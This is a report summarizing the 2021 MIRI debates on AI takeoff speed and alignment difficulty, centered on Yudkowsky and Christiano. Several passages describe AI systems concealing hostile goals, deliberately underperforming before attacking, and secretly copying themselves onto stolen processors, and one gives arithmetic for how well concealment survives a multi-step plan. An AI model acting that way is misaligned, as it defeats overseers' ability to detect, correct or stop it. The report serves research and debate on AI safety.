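# The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: How Alignment Researchers Debated AI Progress and the Difficulty of Alignment

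## Who took part, and what AI could do in autumn 2021

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted them between September and November 2021, when no AGI existed. The speakers disagreed about how AGI would arrive and whether its makers could align it, which means getting it to pursue what they want. Most of them worked on alignment for a living and took seriously the possibility that failure would be a catastrophe for humanity.

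### How the logs came about

The debates took place by typed chat in private channels that MIRI had opened on Discord, a messaging service. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the opening conversations, and he and Richard Ngo, one of the debaters, kept running summaries in shared documents where others could comment. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, edited and posted the results, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting, according to Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

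MIRI posted the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), on November 15. The editors wrote in an opening note that they had fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, links and figures, moved some messages to put the exchange in order, and removed the names of people who did not want to appear. More logs followed over the winter. Barnett (2025), in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, an audio edition with synthetic voices, dates the last three to February 21, 23 and 28, 2022. On March 2, several of the speakers took questions from the public on LessWrong, a discussion forum. MIRI noted in the announcement that they would speak for themselves, not their employers.

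A reader at that session said that LessWrong counted 198,846 words in the series, and asked whether anyone planned to pay for a summary.

The debate is also harder to summarize than most, for a reason that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the one constant participant in the logs, gave in a note of November 6. He had come to the first conversation with guesses about what was stopping people from agreeing with him, while Ngo had come with questions, so in places Yudkowsky seems to dodge what Ngo asked. He also asked that nobody call any one argument his "main" argument, because he picks his arguments to suit the doubts of the person he is talking to. An argument's absence from the next log therefore does not mean that he had dropped it.

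### The speakers

Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AGI for well over a decade. He opened the first conversation by telling Ngo that "alignment is really actually quite extremely difficult." In a separate discussion earlier that September, he had called the situation "incredibly grim" because he thought the field had made almost no progress and he had no promising ideas of his own left to pursue. Soares shared much of this outlook and often restated Yudkowsky's points with his own analogies.

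Ngo had joined OpenAI, the laboratory behind GPT-3, by the time the logs were published. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but he expressed this as uncertainty over a broad range of possible difficulties and did not claim to know a method that would work. Paul Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky about the pace of progress, had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then led OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Filan (2021), who interviewed him that December, introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

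Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and had written a long report that used the computing power of biological brains to estimate when AGI might arrive. Carl Shulman was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Rohin Shah was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined one of the conversations and commented on another. Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky added occasional remarks.

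The table lists the twelve conversations in the same order as MIRI's index page for the series, with the dates they took place.

| Speakers | Dates in 2021 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo, Yudkowsky | Sept. 5–12 | Why a very capable AI might be hard to align |
| Ngo, Yudkowsky | Sept. 14 | Whether Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence yields predictions |
| Yudkowsky, Christiano | Sept. 14–15 | Whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly |
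| Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | Sept. 18–20 | How an AI might come to turn on its operators |
| Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Sept. 20–21 | What each view of AI progress predicts |
| Shulman, Yudkowsky | Sept. 21–22 | How far trend lines can be trusted |
| Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Sept. 22–24 | Whether early prototypes have only small effects |
| Bensinger, Yudkowsky and others | Sept. 23–Oct. 2 | How to forecast any technology |
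| Ngo, with comments by others | Sept. 25 | Whether fairly narrow AI could do much of science |
| Ngo, Yudkowsky | Oct. 4 | How deep an AI's reasoning must go to avert disaster |
| Christiano, Yudkowsky | Oct. 19–Nov. 27 | Near-term predictions, and how human intelligence arose |
| Shah, Yudkowsky | Nov. 6–14 | Whether alignment generalizes as readily as capability |

The series also includes two essays. Yudkowsky wrote a fictional dialogue criticizing Cotra's method for forecasting when AGI will arrive, and Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, published a reply on December 23.

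### What the systems of the time were

Nearly every AI system the speakers cited was a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters. It then adds up the products, applies a small further operation, and passes the results to the next layer. A large network has billions of parameters.

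Training starts with random parameter values and adjusts them automatically. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and calculates for each parameter whether a slight increase would make that error larger or smaller. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with new batches millions of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Engineers choose the data, the measure of error and the layout of the network. Much of the worry about alignment comes from the fact that they have to find out afterwards, if they can, what the finished network computes internally.

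A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. To write, it predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

In the years before the conversations, researchers had found that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the models grow. Its simplest form is L = k·N^(−a), where L is the part of the error that training can still remove, N is the number of parameters (or the amount of data or computing power), and k and a are constants fitted to measurements. Every tenfold increase in N cuts L by the same proportion. If a is 0.08, for example, L falls by about 17 percent with ten times the parameters and by about 31 percent with a hundred times. A laboratory can therefore estimate a model's error before training it. The curve does not predict which abilities a given drop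 in error will bring, and both sides argued about this.

OpenAI's language models came up more than any other systems. GPT-2 (2019) could write a few plausible paragraphs. GPT-3 (2020) had about a hundred times as many parameters and could often take on a new task, such as translating or answering questions, after seeing only a few examples in the user's text. Codex (2021) was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on computer code, and programmers were starting to use it to complete their lines. These models were much weaker than today's agents, which can work for hours on their own. ChatGPT was still a year away, and GPT-3's writing easily became incoherent. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a mass of memorized shallow patterns, "very unlike the way that natural selection built humans," while Ngo thought it noteworthy that a system could do reasoning tasks at all with so little sign of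 wanting anything.

DeepMind's game-playing systems came from a different line of work. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves with a search through possible continuations. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero was not given the rules for its search, and it learned Atari video games too. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that needed far less play to learn the Atari games, appeared during the conversations, and Yudkowsky soon brought it to Christiano as evidence.

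The other DeepMind system was AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it won the regular blind contest in protein structure prediction by a wide margin. Yudkowsky was most interested in the fact that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to begin replacing other ways of working out a protein's structure.

### The earlier debates

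Yudkowsky had already debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson, in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI better than humans at designing AI would build a smarter one, which would build a smarter one still, and that this process might take weeks or even hours. He called this FOOM. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors making partial advances over decades, and thought the first machines of human ability were more likely to be copies of human brains run on computers. Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 conversations, contributed a guest post. Hanson and Yudkowsky held a live debate in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collected the whole exchange two years later, in 730 pages by Haggstrom's (2013) count. In the first of the 2021 logs, Yudkowsky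 said that Hanson, as he remembered it, had expected AI to need separate training for each domain, and that GPT-3 had then covered many domains with a simpler design than even Yudkowsky had thought necessary. Ngo agreed with him on this point against Hanson. But it settles only part of their disagreement, because GPT-3 became general when people gave a network more text and computing power, not through an AI improving itself. It is therefore little evidence about whether self-improvement would take hours or decades.

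By 2021 Christiano had taken over the case for gradual progress, and his version relied less on brain copies and more on ordinary economics. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that somewhat weaker AIs will have already changed the world a great deal before a very powerful AI arrives. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it. As a test, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (At present a doubling takes about 25 years.) He called this a slow takeoff, which is a confusing name because a four-year doubling would be extremely fast by historical standards. He was not certain of this view, and the blogger Scott Alexander reported in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff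 about one chance in three. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, and on September 14 Yudkowsky went through it paragraph by paragraph in the chat, mostly with scorn. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated the question directly.

### Two questions

Christiano thought AI would become powerful gradually, and Yudkowsky thought it would happen suddenly. This report calls these the gradual view and the sudden view. Alexander explained why people who worry about AI care so much about the difference. If progress is gradual, they can study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, make mistakes that are not fatal, and give governments time to notice. If it is sudden, the method for keeping AI under control must be ready beforehand, and nobody will have tried it on anything comparable.

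Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how hard it will be to align a powerful AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI. Within that time, one of them would have to use it to stop everybody else from building one that destroys the world, and would have to get this right on the first try. Ngo doubted that the task had to be so hard, because AIs might be doing most of the alignment research before any of them became that dangerous.

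The two subjects are mixed together throughout the logs, but answering one does not answer the other. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky allowed that some weaker AI might well give its makers a visible warning, for instance by trying to hide things from them, but he expected them to mistake it for good behavior. Even if they understood the warning and stopped to fix the problem, he thought, they would not know how, and somebody else would go ahead.

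## Yudkowsky's case for sudden progress

Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's case in *Takeoff speeds* rested on one bad inference. Christiano observes that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. From this he infers that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. Yudkowsky mostly accepted the observation, since people looking back can always find some earlier system to point to. But he denied that the conclusion followed, and he spent much of his commentary of September 14 arguing this point.

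### The 95 percent argument

Yudkowsky gave a numerical example in which an AI depends on twenty important ideas and an earlier system had nineteen of them. On his reading, Christiano has to assume that a system with 95 percent of the technology will have at least 10 percent of the effect. This modest-sounding assumption would imply that an AI that could take over the world would always come after one that could do a tenth as much, and people would probably notice the earlier one.

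There are two steps between a technology and its effects. The technology gives a system certain abilities, and the abilities then change something in the world. Yudkowsky thought either step could be uneven. For the first he cited AlphaGo. If one counts everything that went into it, down to the matrix multiplication and the chips, very little was new, and by his account it still leapt above the trend in Go programs. (Christiano disputed the size of the leap.)

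Yudkowsky asked for precedents in which having most of the ideas behind a technology produced a proportionate share of its effect. He argued that nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that the last idea can therefore make the difference between a technology that works and one that nobody uses. He also could not think of an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, which suggested to him that rewards are not proportional to ideas. His third example was that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

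Bitcoin is a better example than Amazon. Amazon's rivals lost their customers to Amazon, but a slightly weaker AI that arrives first has no stronger AI to compete with. Bitcoin avoids this problem because Yudkowsky asked about the year before it existed. Yet bitcoins were worth next to nothing in their first year, and their total value took about twelve years to reach a trillion dollars. This gradual effect from a sudden design is roughly what Christiano would expect.

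The examples show that a precursor can be close to a later technology in design without being close to it in effect. Yudkowsky said he was only offering possible histories in which Christiano's premise held and his conclusion failed. Such histories are enough to rebut the claim that weaker AI *must* transform the world first, but not the claim that it probably will. To rebut the weaker claim, he would have to show that AGI resembles Bitcoin more than it resembles, say, the computer. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten that both men picked the comparisons that suited them. He added that Yudkowsky had reviewed most of these analogies in a 2013 paper, found them contradictory, and concluded that one should reason about how AI would work instead.

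Yudkowsky had a better point about time. Christiano needs the weaker AI to come years earlier, because his test is a four-year doubling of world output, but Yudkowsky argued that "before" could mean five days. The almost-critical nuclear reactor came only an hour before the critical one. Christiano had argued that general ability will first appear in a rather weak system, since designers will want it badly enough to accept higher costs and lower speed. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but asked what would stop the system's builders from giving it a hundred times more computing power. The system might also be weak only in some respects. It might already be able to write code and do exact arithmetic, and its builders might connect it to a program that becomes superhuman at Go after a day of playing itself. Our ancestors had none of these advantages when they first began to think in general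 terms.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted a concrete picture of the four years in which AI doubles the world economy. He asked what kind of AI could do that yet not help build a better AI, and why nobody would build the more general system in the meantime. He thought Christiano had offered no such picture and had instead treated smooth progress as the default, rebutting the arguments against it one by one and then returning to it. He said one could write the same kind of essay with sudden progress as the default. That is true, but it also counts against assuming sudden progress. The best story he could think of was that somebody uses an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade a few rich countries to open their borders and permit more housing, and output doubles. He was willing to grant this scenario but did not think it would save anyone.

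### An AI that can hide most of what it does

The second step, from ability to effect, can be uneven because of how other people react. Imagine an AI whose aims conflict with those of its operators, and which can disguise 95 percent of the meaning of its actions. If it attacked, the operators would understand the other 5 percent and shut it down, so it does nothing hostile. The same is true of an AI that can disguise 98 percent. Acting becomes worthwhile only when the AI is very confident that it can hide everything. Its hostile behavior then goes from nothing to a full attack, even though its ability to hide has risen smoothly.

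Some arithmetic, which is not Yudkowsky's, makes the step look sharper. If an AI can hide any single action 95 percent of the time, a fifty-action plan stays hidden about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per action, the plan stays hidden about 60 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 95 percent. An improvement that would look tiny on a graph of concealment ability turns a plan that would probably be detected into one that would probably stay hidden.

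In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the point to economic growth. He imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year and then attack. During that year, growth looks disappointing because people get less out of the AI than it could give them.

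Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the AI's operators. Suppose their AI can design microscopic factories, but not ones good enough to prevent other people from building a dangerous AGI. (His example of good enough, offered as a euphemism, was making two strawberries identical down to the cell and putting them on a plate.) If the operators showed off what they had, they would attract unwelcome attention without becoming any safer. So they wait, and the world does not see the intermediate system.

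The argument about the AI is weakest in assuming that the AI judges its own powers correctly. An AI that overestimates how well it can hide will act too early, and its operators will catch it and learn something. Yudkowsky expected early, clumsy attempts at concealment but doubted that people would make good use of them. An AI that hides only its bad intentions can also still write software and earn its owners a great deal of money, so concealment delays the large economic effects that Christiano predicted only if the AI also hides its ability by holding back on its work.

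### Continuous processes with uneven results

Yudkowsky's case doesn't require the underlying progress in AI to be discontinuous. He said that some step in a process is always continuous on some level, but that the real world can "do discontinuous things to you anyways."

Alexander gives the clearest illustration, an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about an improvement on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Researchers may later find the right measure and draw a regular curve through both years, but that curve would not have helped anyone watching the benchmark at the time.

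Yudkowsky's own example was the September 11, 2001 attacks. A year earlier, no attack a tenth as large got a tenth of the news coverage. Even if there had been a smaller attack, he said, the world would not have responded to the two in proportion to their size.

Yudkowsky thought world output was different because it really is smooth and tends to stay that way. He argued that it is the sum of more small things than almost any other number. Products also pass through many stages, each with its own bottleneck, so a large improvement in one stage barely changes the total, and regulation holds back much of what remains. Christiano had described the sudden view as growth going from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect growth ever to reach 3,000 percent. He expected it to stay at about 5 percent (Christiano later put the current figure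 at 3 to 4) until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds."

The end can be abrupt because an AGI would not have to work through the economy. If it can build machines that copy themselves from raw materials, it needs no customers, suppliers or permits, and the bottlenecks that return economic output to its trend no longer apply. The 95 percent argument is most convincing here. A team with 95 percent of the technology for an artificial bacterium does not get even 10 percent of the effect, because a bacterium that almost reproduces does not spread.

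So an ordinary-looking growth figure would be almost no evidence about whether Yudkowsky was right. A four-year doubling would count against him, and he said the case against one happening before the end was "massively overdetermined."

### The argument from secrets

Christiano had already made an economic argument against this view. If some sum of money could buy an AGI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and made enormous profits for half a year. Investors would therefore fund the intermediate steps.

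Yudkowsky answered the next day with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel uses "secrets" to mean things that a person could find out but few people have, as distinct from things everyone knows and mysteries nobody will ever solve. He thinks innovation in rich countries slowed when people stopped believing in secrets. Yudkowsky said that Christiano's account of investors assumes AGI involves no secrets. Investors would have to know which line of research leads to AGI and how profitable each stage will be, be free to act on that knowledge, and have acted on it as early as possible.

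If that fails, one group could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. The world would then go straight from smaller systems to one ten times larger, and nobody would have built or sold those in between. This could happen even if the field as a whole were spending a trillion dollars, if that money was going to slightly different approaches.

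Yudkowsky thought this had happened often in technical history, and he gave AlphaGo as a recent example. Companies were investing billions in better software and several small groups were writing game-playing programs, but no other team of about fifteen people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He expected AGI to come from a project openly aiming at it, probably as a research prototype, and prototypes are well ahead of anything on sale. The earlier version of the system might also have looked too dull for a board of directors to spend a hundred million dollars scaling it up.

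To show what a world without such secrets would be like, he described dath ilan, a world from his own fiction. Unlike on Earth, investors there had worked out long before Covid-19 that vaccine factories would be very profitable in a pandemic, so the factories already existed and started up as soon as prediction markets forecast the disease.

On September 20, Yudkowsky also pointed to falling prices around Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company whose troubles he had been reading about for weeks. He argued that financial markets have far more participants than AI research and are much easier to enter, so if even they react late, nobody should count on investors in AI to be early. Christiano replied the next morning that the market was down 1.5 percent since Friday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a move of that size was close to noise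 and said he had meant the wider swings near Evergrande itself. It was not a strong example in any case, because prices can fall sharply when a risk becomes a fact, even if traders had already allowed for it.

Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might not depend on a secret. He could imagine it coming from an approach that had already made people rich and was now crowded with competitors, each adding small improvements, as in chip manufacturing. (Even there, he remarked, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was ahead of rivals who were spending billions.) But he would not accept this as the starting assumption, and he wanted to hear how Christiano knew it. Christiano agreed that big jumps happen where few people are working, but he expected that by the time AGI was close, trillions of dollars would be going into AI and little would remain for a small group to find. They disagreed about whether the part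 of the field that mattered for AGI would be crowded.

### What Yudkowsky left open

Yudkowsky told one story in some detail. A laboratory tries out an AI on a dozen internal projects, then sets its successor to improving itself. The results are so good that the staff give it ten times the computing power. Meanwhile, they seriously debate whether to tell Karnofsky and decide not to. The system works out that humans exist and that it should hide its abilities from them, and it uses stolen processors to build a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky immediately warned readers not to treat this story as what he believed. He wrote that people tend to assume his whole outlook depends on whichever example he has just given, and that any change to the example refutes it.

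His view does not specify how long the final stage takes, either. Cotra recalled him estimating that AI would take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years to go from below human ability to far above it, and he agreed. Christiano expected about a couple of years, so both could be right on this point. They disagreed about how much AI would already have changed the world before that stage.

Yudkowsky also did not name a year. At one point Cotra said he put the chance of doom by 2030 above two-thirds, but Bensinger later added a note to the log calling this a misunderstanding. She also cited his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan as a sign that he did have strong opinions about timing. He replied that claiming to know anything about the future at all was daring enough.

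Yudkowsky claimed to know very little about the years before the end. He compared AI to a rocket, whose path is easier to predict once it has climbed out of the turbulent air near the ground. Asked about Codex, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

Christiano found this exasperating. Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprised people with Christiano's views, and Christiano wanted to know what Yudkowsky himself had expected. Christiano argued that if two views make the same predictions until the world ends, neither can claim the better record. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's view had a similar problem, because people can always find a graph on which the latest shock was on trend. He said he could not have predicted in 2015 that Go in particular would jump above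 its trend, and would have had to bet on a whole collection of trends.

That is a fair reason for not naming Go, but as Cotra pointed out, Yudkowsky should still say how many trends in such a collection he expects to break, and by how much. Christiano said they would have a bet if Yudkowsky could give him any way of counting the breaks. Yudkowsky doubted that they would get very far.

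## Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano offered to bet against Yudkowsky on almost any number, including wages, the sizes of industries and the price of computing power, and said in advance that he would choose his side by extending the existing trend. He expected AI to improve gradually, much as computers, cars and solar panels had, with heavy investment along the way. He had the same expectation in his 2018 essay, where he argued that before any extremely capable AI there would be a slightly worse one that changed the world almost as much.

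### The four-year doubling

Christiano's test of a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years (about 19 percent growth a year) before it first doubles in one year (100 percent). The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, almost every takeoff would pass, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year interval in which it also doubles, unless output fell in the other three years. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) before a two-year one (41 percent).

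If the first one-year doubling of output happens during 2031, for example, the test also requires the four-year doubling to begin by the start of 2027.

Christiano chose world output because his claim was about usefulness. Benchmarks cannot measure that, since a program may beat the champion at a game that hardly anyone pays for. In the chat he said that being worth a lot of money was his only general way to tell whether people cared about something. Using output also let him avoid arguments over whether a particular program had faced serious competition.

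World output includes sectors that AI might be slow to affect, such as housing and healthcare. When Christiano discussed this with Cotra and Yudkowsky a week later, he said he did not much care about those sectors. He was more interested in whether the industries that make chips, data centers and solar panels would grow explosively, and most of all in what happens when AI improves its own software. Defenders of the gradual view have since proposed a narrower measure, the yearly revenue of general AI systems, which they expect to reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth becomes explosive.

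### Why "slow" means larger effects sooner

Three years before superintelligent AI arrives, Christiano expects AI to be driving faster economic growth than any in history, whereas on the sudden view the world may still look quite ordinary. "Slow" takeoff therefore means that AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner.

Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they expect the large effects later too if one counts forward from 2021 instead of back from the arrival. He thought an honest graph would show the slow line starting to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaking after it. He was right that the arrival date is not independent of the dispute. But Christiano's phrase holds for any given arrival date, and that comparison is the one that matters to somebody deciding what kind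 of world to prepare for.

### Why a worse system should come first

Christiano thought that if an AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, a system that could do the same in a month would have existed years earlier and would have done it first. The same argument applies to the system that takes a month, and so on back to the slowest system that can do it at all. Similarly, if an AGI would give its owner decisive military superiority, he thought somebody could have spent less on a weaker AGI earlier and used its large military advantage to take the property of the stronger AGI's would-be owner.

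This settles only the order, which Yudkowsky accepted. To argue for a gap of years, Christiano added that people build things as soon as they are worth building. In his first exchange with Yudkowsky, using Codex as his example, he said a jump depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal. He thought they build it somewhat before, and that it becomes a bigger deal as they improve it. The Wright brothers' airplane, for example, had to get much better before it was important, which is also why so few people were working on it.

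Christiano's last step was to argue that big jumps should turn up where few people work. Yudkowsky had suggested an AI that works only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network that makes it easier to train. Christiano replied that this will happen to individual projects all the time but not to the best systems in the field, whose builders have already taken the easy gains. He was surprised when research produced something worth far more than it cost, though not by a tenfold return in a case picked because it went well. He saw only a long slog in crowded fields such as translation, image recognition and self-driving cars.

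He allowed for one exception, a newcomer that improves faster than the leaders. The world would see a jump if the newcomer released nothing until it was far ahead, but Christiano was betting that it would first release a system slightly worse than the leader's.

This reasoning partly answers Yudkowsky's argument from secrets. Investors do not have to foresee the route to AGI if each product along the way makes money, because they can use sales to decide where to look next. The answer fails if the systems just short of AGI are poor products, as Yudkowsky expected.

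### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two species are closely related, but only humans build cities. If AI just short of the human level is as incapable of human work as a chimpanzee is, it will not transform anything.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait can change very fast when it is not being selected for. Engineers will be optimizing AI for usefulness from the beginning, so its usefulness should rise more steadily.

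He also put a limit on how much the human case can prove. If his explanation had probability p before anyone looked at apes, then the leap from ape to human had a probability of at least p if intelligence is an ordinary technology, and at most 1 if it is special. Seeing the leap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is special by no more than 1/p. If p is one half, the odds at most double, but if p is one in twenty, they could rise twentyfold.

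So a lot depends on p, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano was treating an unproven story as a strong default. He also argued that the leap is evidence about what can be built, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a great many domains at once. Christiano's explanation does not rule out such a change, but it gives a reason to think that engineers, who want general ability, will find it while their systems are still too weak for it to be dangerous.

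### The crossover point

Christiano's essay answers the idea that self-improvement will make AI progress explode by arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In the live debate, he turned this into an argument about speed.

Christiano treated AI progress as the sum of contributions from human researchers and from AI, with AI's contribution starting small and growing faster. When the two are about equal, AI is improving AI roughly as fast as people were. If people were taking about a year to double AI's impact, the first doubling after AI takes over should also take something like a year, rather than weeks. Later doublings get shorter. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its impact in ten seconds, since it would already have overtaken them when it could do so in a year. He said culture overtook biological evolution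 when it was as fast as evolution, not when it was infinitely fast.

Yudkowsky asked exactly when our ancestors' intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, because he did not know what to put on the vertical axis. Christiano proposed tracking how much computing power a given task requires as methods improve, or holding spending fixed and tracking the quality of the results. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. The lack of an agreed measure is a serious gap in the argument, because "as fast as human researchers" means little without one, and a measure that works for one task may not work for AI research as a whole.

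Yudkowsky also asked whether the prediction would fail if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with whatever delays occur in practice, and that he would be wrong if a human gatekeeper came to limit everything. His prediction did not require humans and AI to work together, although he thought the combination would probably be faster than AI alone.

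The argument depends on people using AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use it, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and that one day changed. He also accepted that the starting pace could be faster than a year if human investment in AI rose very steeply just before the crossover.

### What Cotra and Shulman added

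Cotra restated the disagreement without referring to world output, by asking how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence with no human help. All three speakers agreed that GPT-3 would never get there, but at some point, as AI improves, the time becomes finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects it to drop from infinity to a fairly short time, while Christiano expects it to drop to a long time and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

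He guessed that the time would then halve about every year. At that rate, roughly thirteen years separate an AI that needs two years from one that needs two hours, so the slower AI would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier, as it must to finish before the faster one exists.

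Cotra also asked why Yudkowsky thought the decisive innovation was still to come. If some early change in the brains of birds or primates had made larger brains more useful, then the equivalent in AI might already have happened, with the invention of neural networks or of the method for training them. She thought the trends she was extending already included innovations as large as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.

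Shulman defended the trends themselves. The scaling laws had held over eight or nine powers of ten, which made him pretty confident about the next two but not about the next ten. Yudkowsky compared them to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He said people had kept its graph looking steady by changing what they plotted, while home computers stopped getting much faster. Shulman agreed that trends change, and more often the further out one looks, but said that human judgments of how much sense a model makes had so far followed the benchmarks.

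The other obstacle was regulation, which Shulman and Yudkowsky debated sector by sector in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Shulman did not believe that regulation would block every large gain. US law permitted robotic factories and automated warehouses, he argued, and the limit was what robots could do cheaply enough. Software was an industry of nearly half a trillion dollars whose internal workings were almost entirely unregulated, and finance was worth over a trillion. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve more people. He thought very capable chatbots, working in sales or coaching manual workers, would be enough to more than double output. His estimate allowed for cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift toward services that have not become more productive.

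Yudkowsky found this list too optimistic. He said the same style of reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would let companies build Covid vaccine factories and sell doses long before American approval. Shulman answered that drugs are among the most regulated tenth of the economy, and that past growth figures already include the effects of a normal amount of foolish decisions. He admitted losing an even bet on whether the United States would control the pandemic, though he had won one on vaccines arriving unusually fast. His argument about past growth is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on judging which countries will behave sensibly.

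Shulman was closer to Yudkowsky on the final stage of AI progress. He expected broadly human-level AI to produce an intelligence explosion in less than a year, after weaker systems had already created a great deal of economic value. His agreement with Christiano was also not fully independent, since Christiano had heard his arguments about brains, and Cotra joked that Shulman was the source of all her foundation's opinions.

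Later work on the gradual side has also moved toward short timescales. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano's test could fail even in Davidson's scenario if growth stayed ordinary until AI reached the 20 percent mark.

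### What would have counted against it

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would make him think Yudkowsky's view of AI progress was right. Christiano named AI that looks very smart but adds little value, and slow growth of the AI industry as a whole. He would also have taken notice of any large break in the relation between a model's size and its performance, such as a new design that improved performance on a task of obvious economic value as much as making the model ten times larger would. One such break would not have been enough, since he thought each important task might have one. Shulman named a similar sign, in which a discovery much bigger than the transformer caused a sudden drop in error on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American undergraduates.

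Christiano also said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because a field that grows so abruptly has not had time to use up its easy gains.

He also listed things he did not expect before the four-year doubling, including prototype factories that build other factories in under two years, AI that passes a properly run Turing test without being economically valuable, and automated researchers able to do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. The automated researchers are the easiest to check because they don't require physical construction. But Christiano allowed that such things might happen at the beginning of the four years, so anyone who sees one may have to wait up to four years to find out whether he was wrong.

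## Whether AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 broke the trend

Yudkowsky thought sudden progress in AI had already happened, and DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 were among his examples. He said they had caught people who reason like Christiano "flatfooted." Christiano replied that Yudkowsky overestimated how far DeepMind's Go programs had jumped, and a week later he tried to calculate the size of the jump. The question in both cases is whether there was a trend break, meaning a result well above what earlier progress on the same measure would have predicted.

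### From Crazy Stone to AlphaZero

By 2012 the best Go programs, such as Crazy Stone and Zen, played like strong amateurs. They evaluated a move by simulating thousands of partly random games after it, and searched more deeply into the moves that did well. Very few people worked on these programs. Christiano said a single programmer had done most of the work on Zen.

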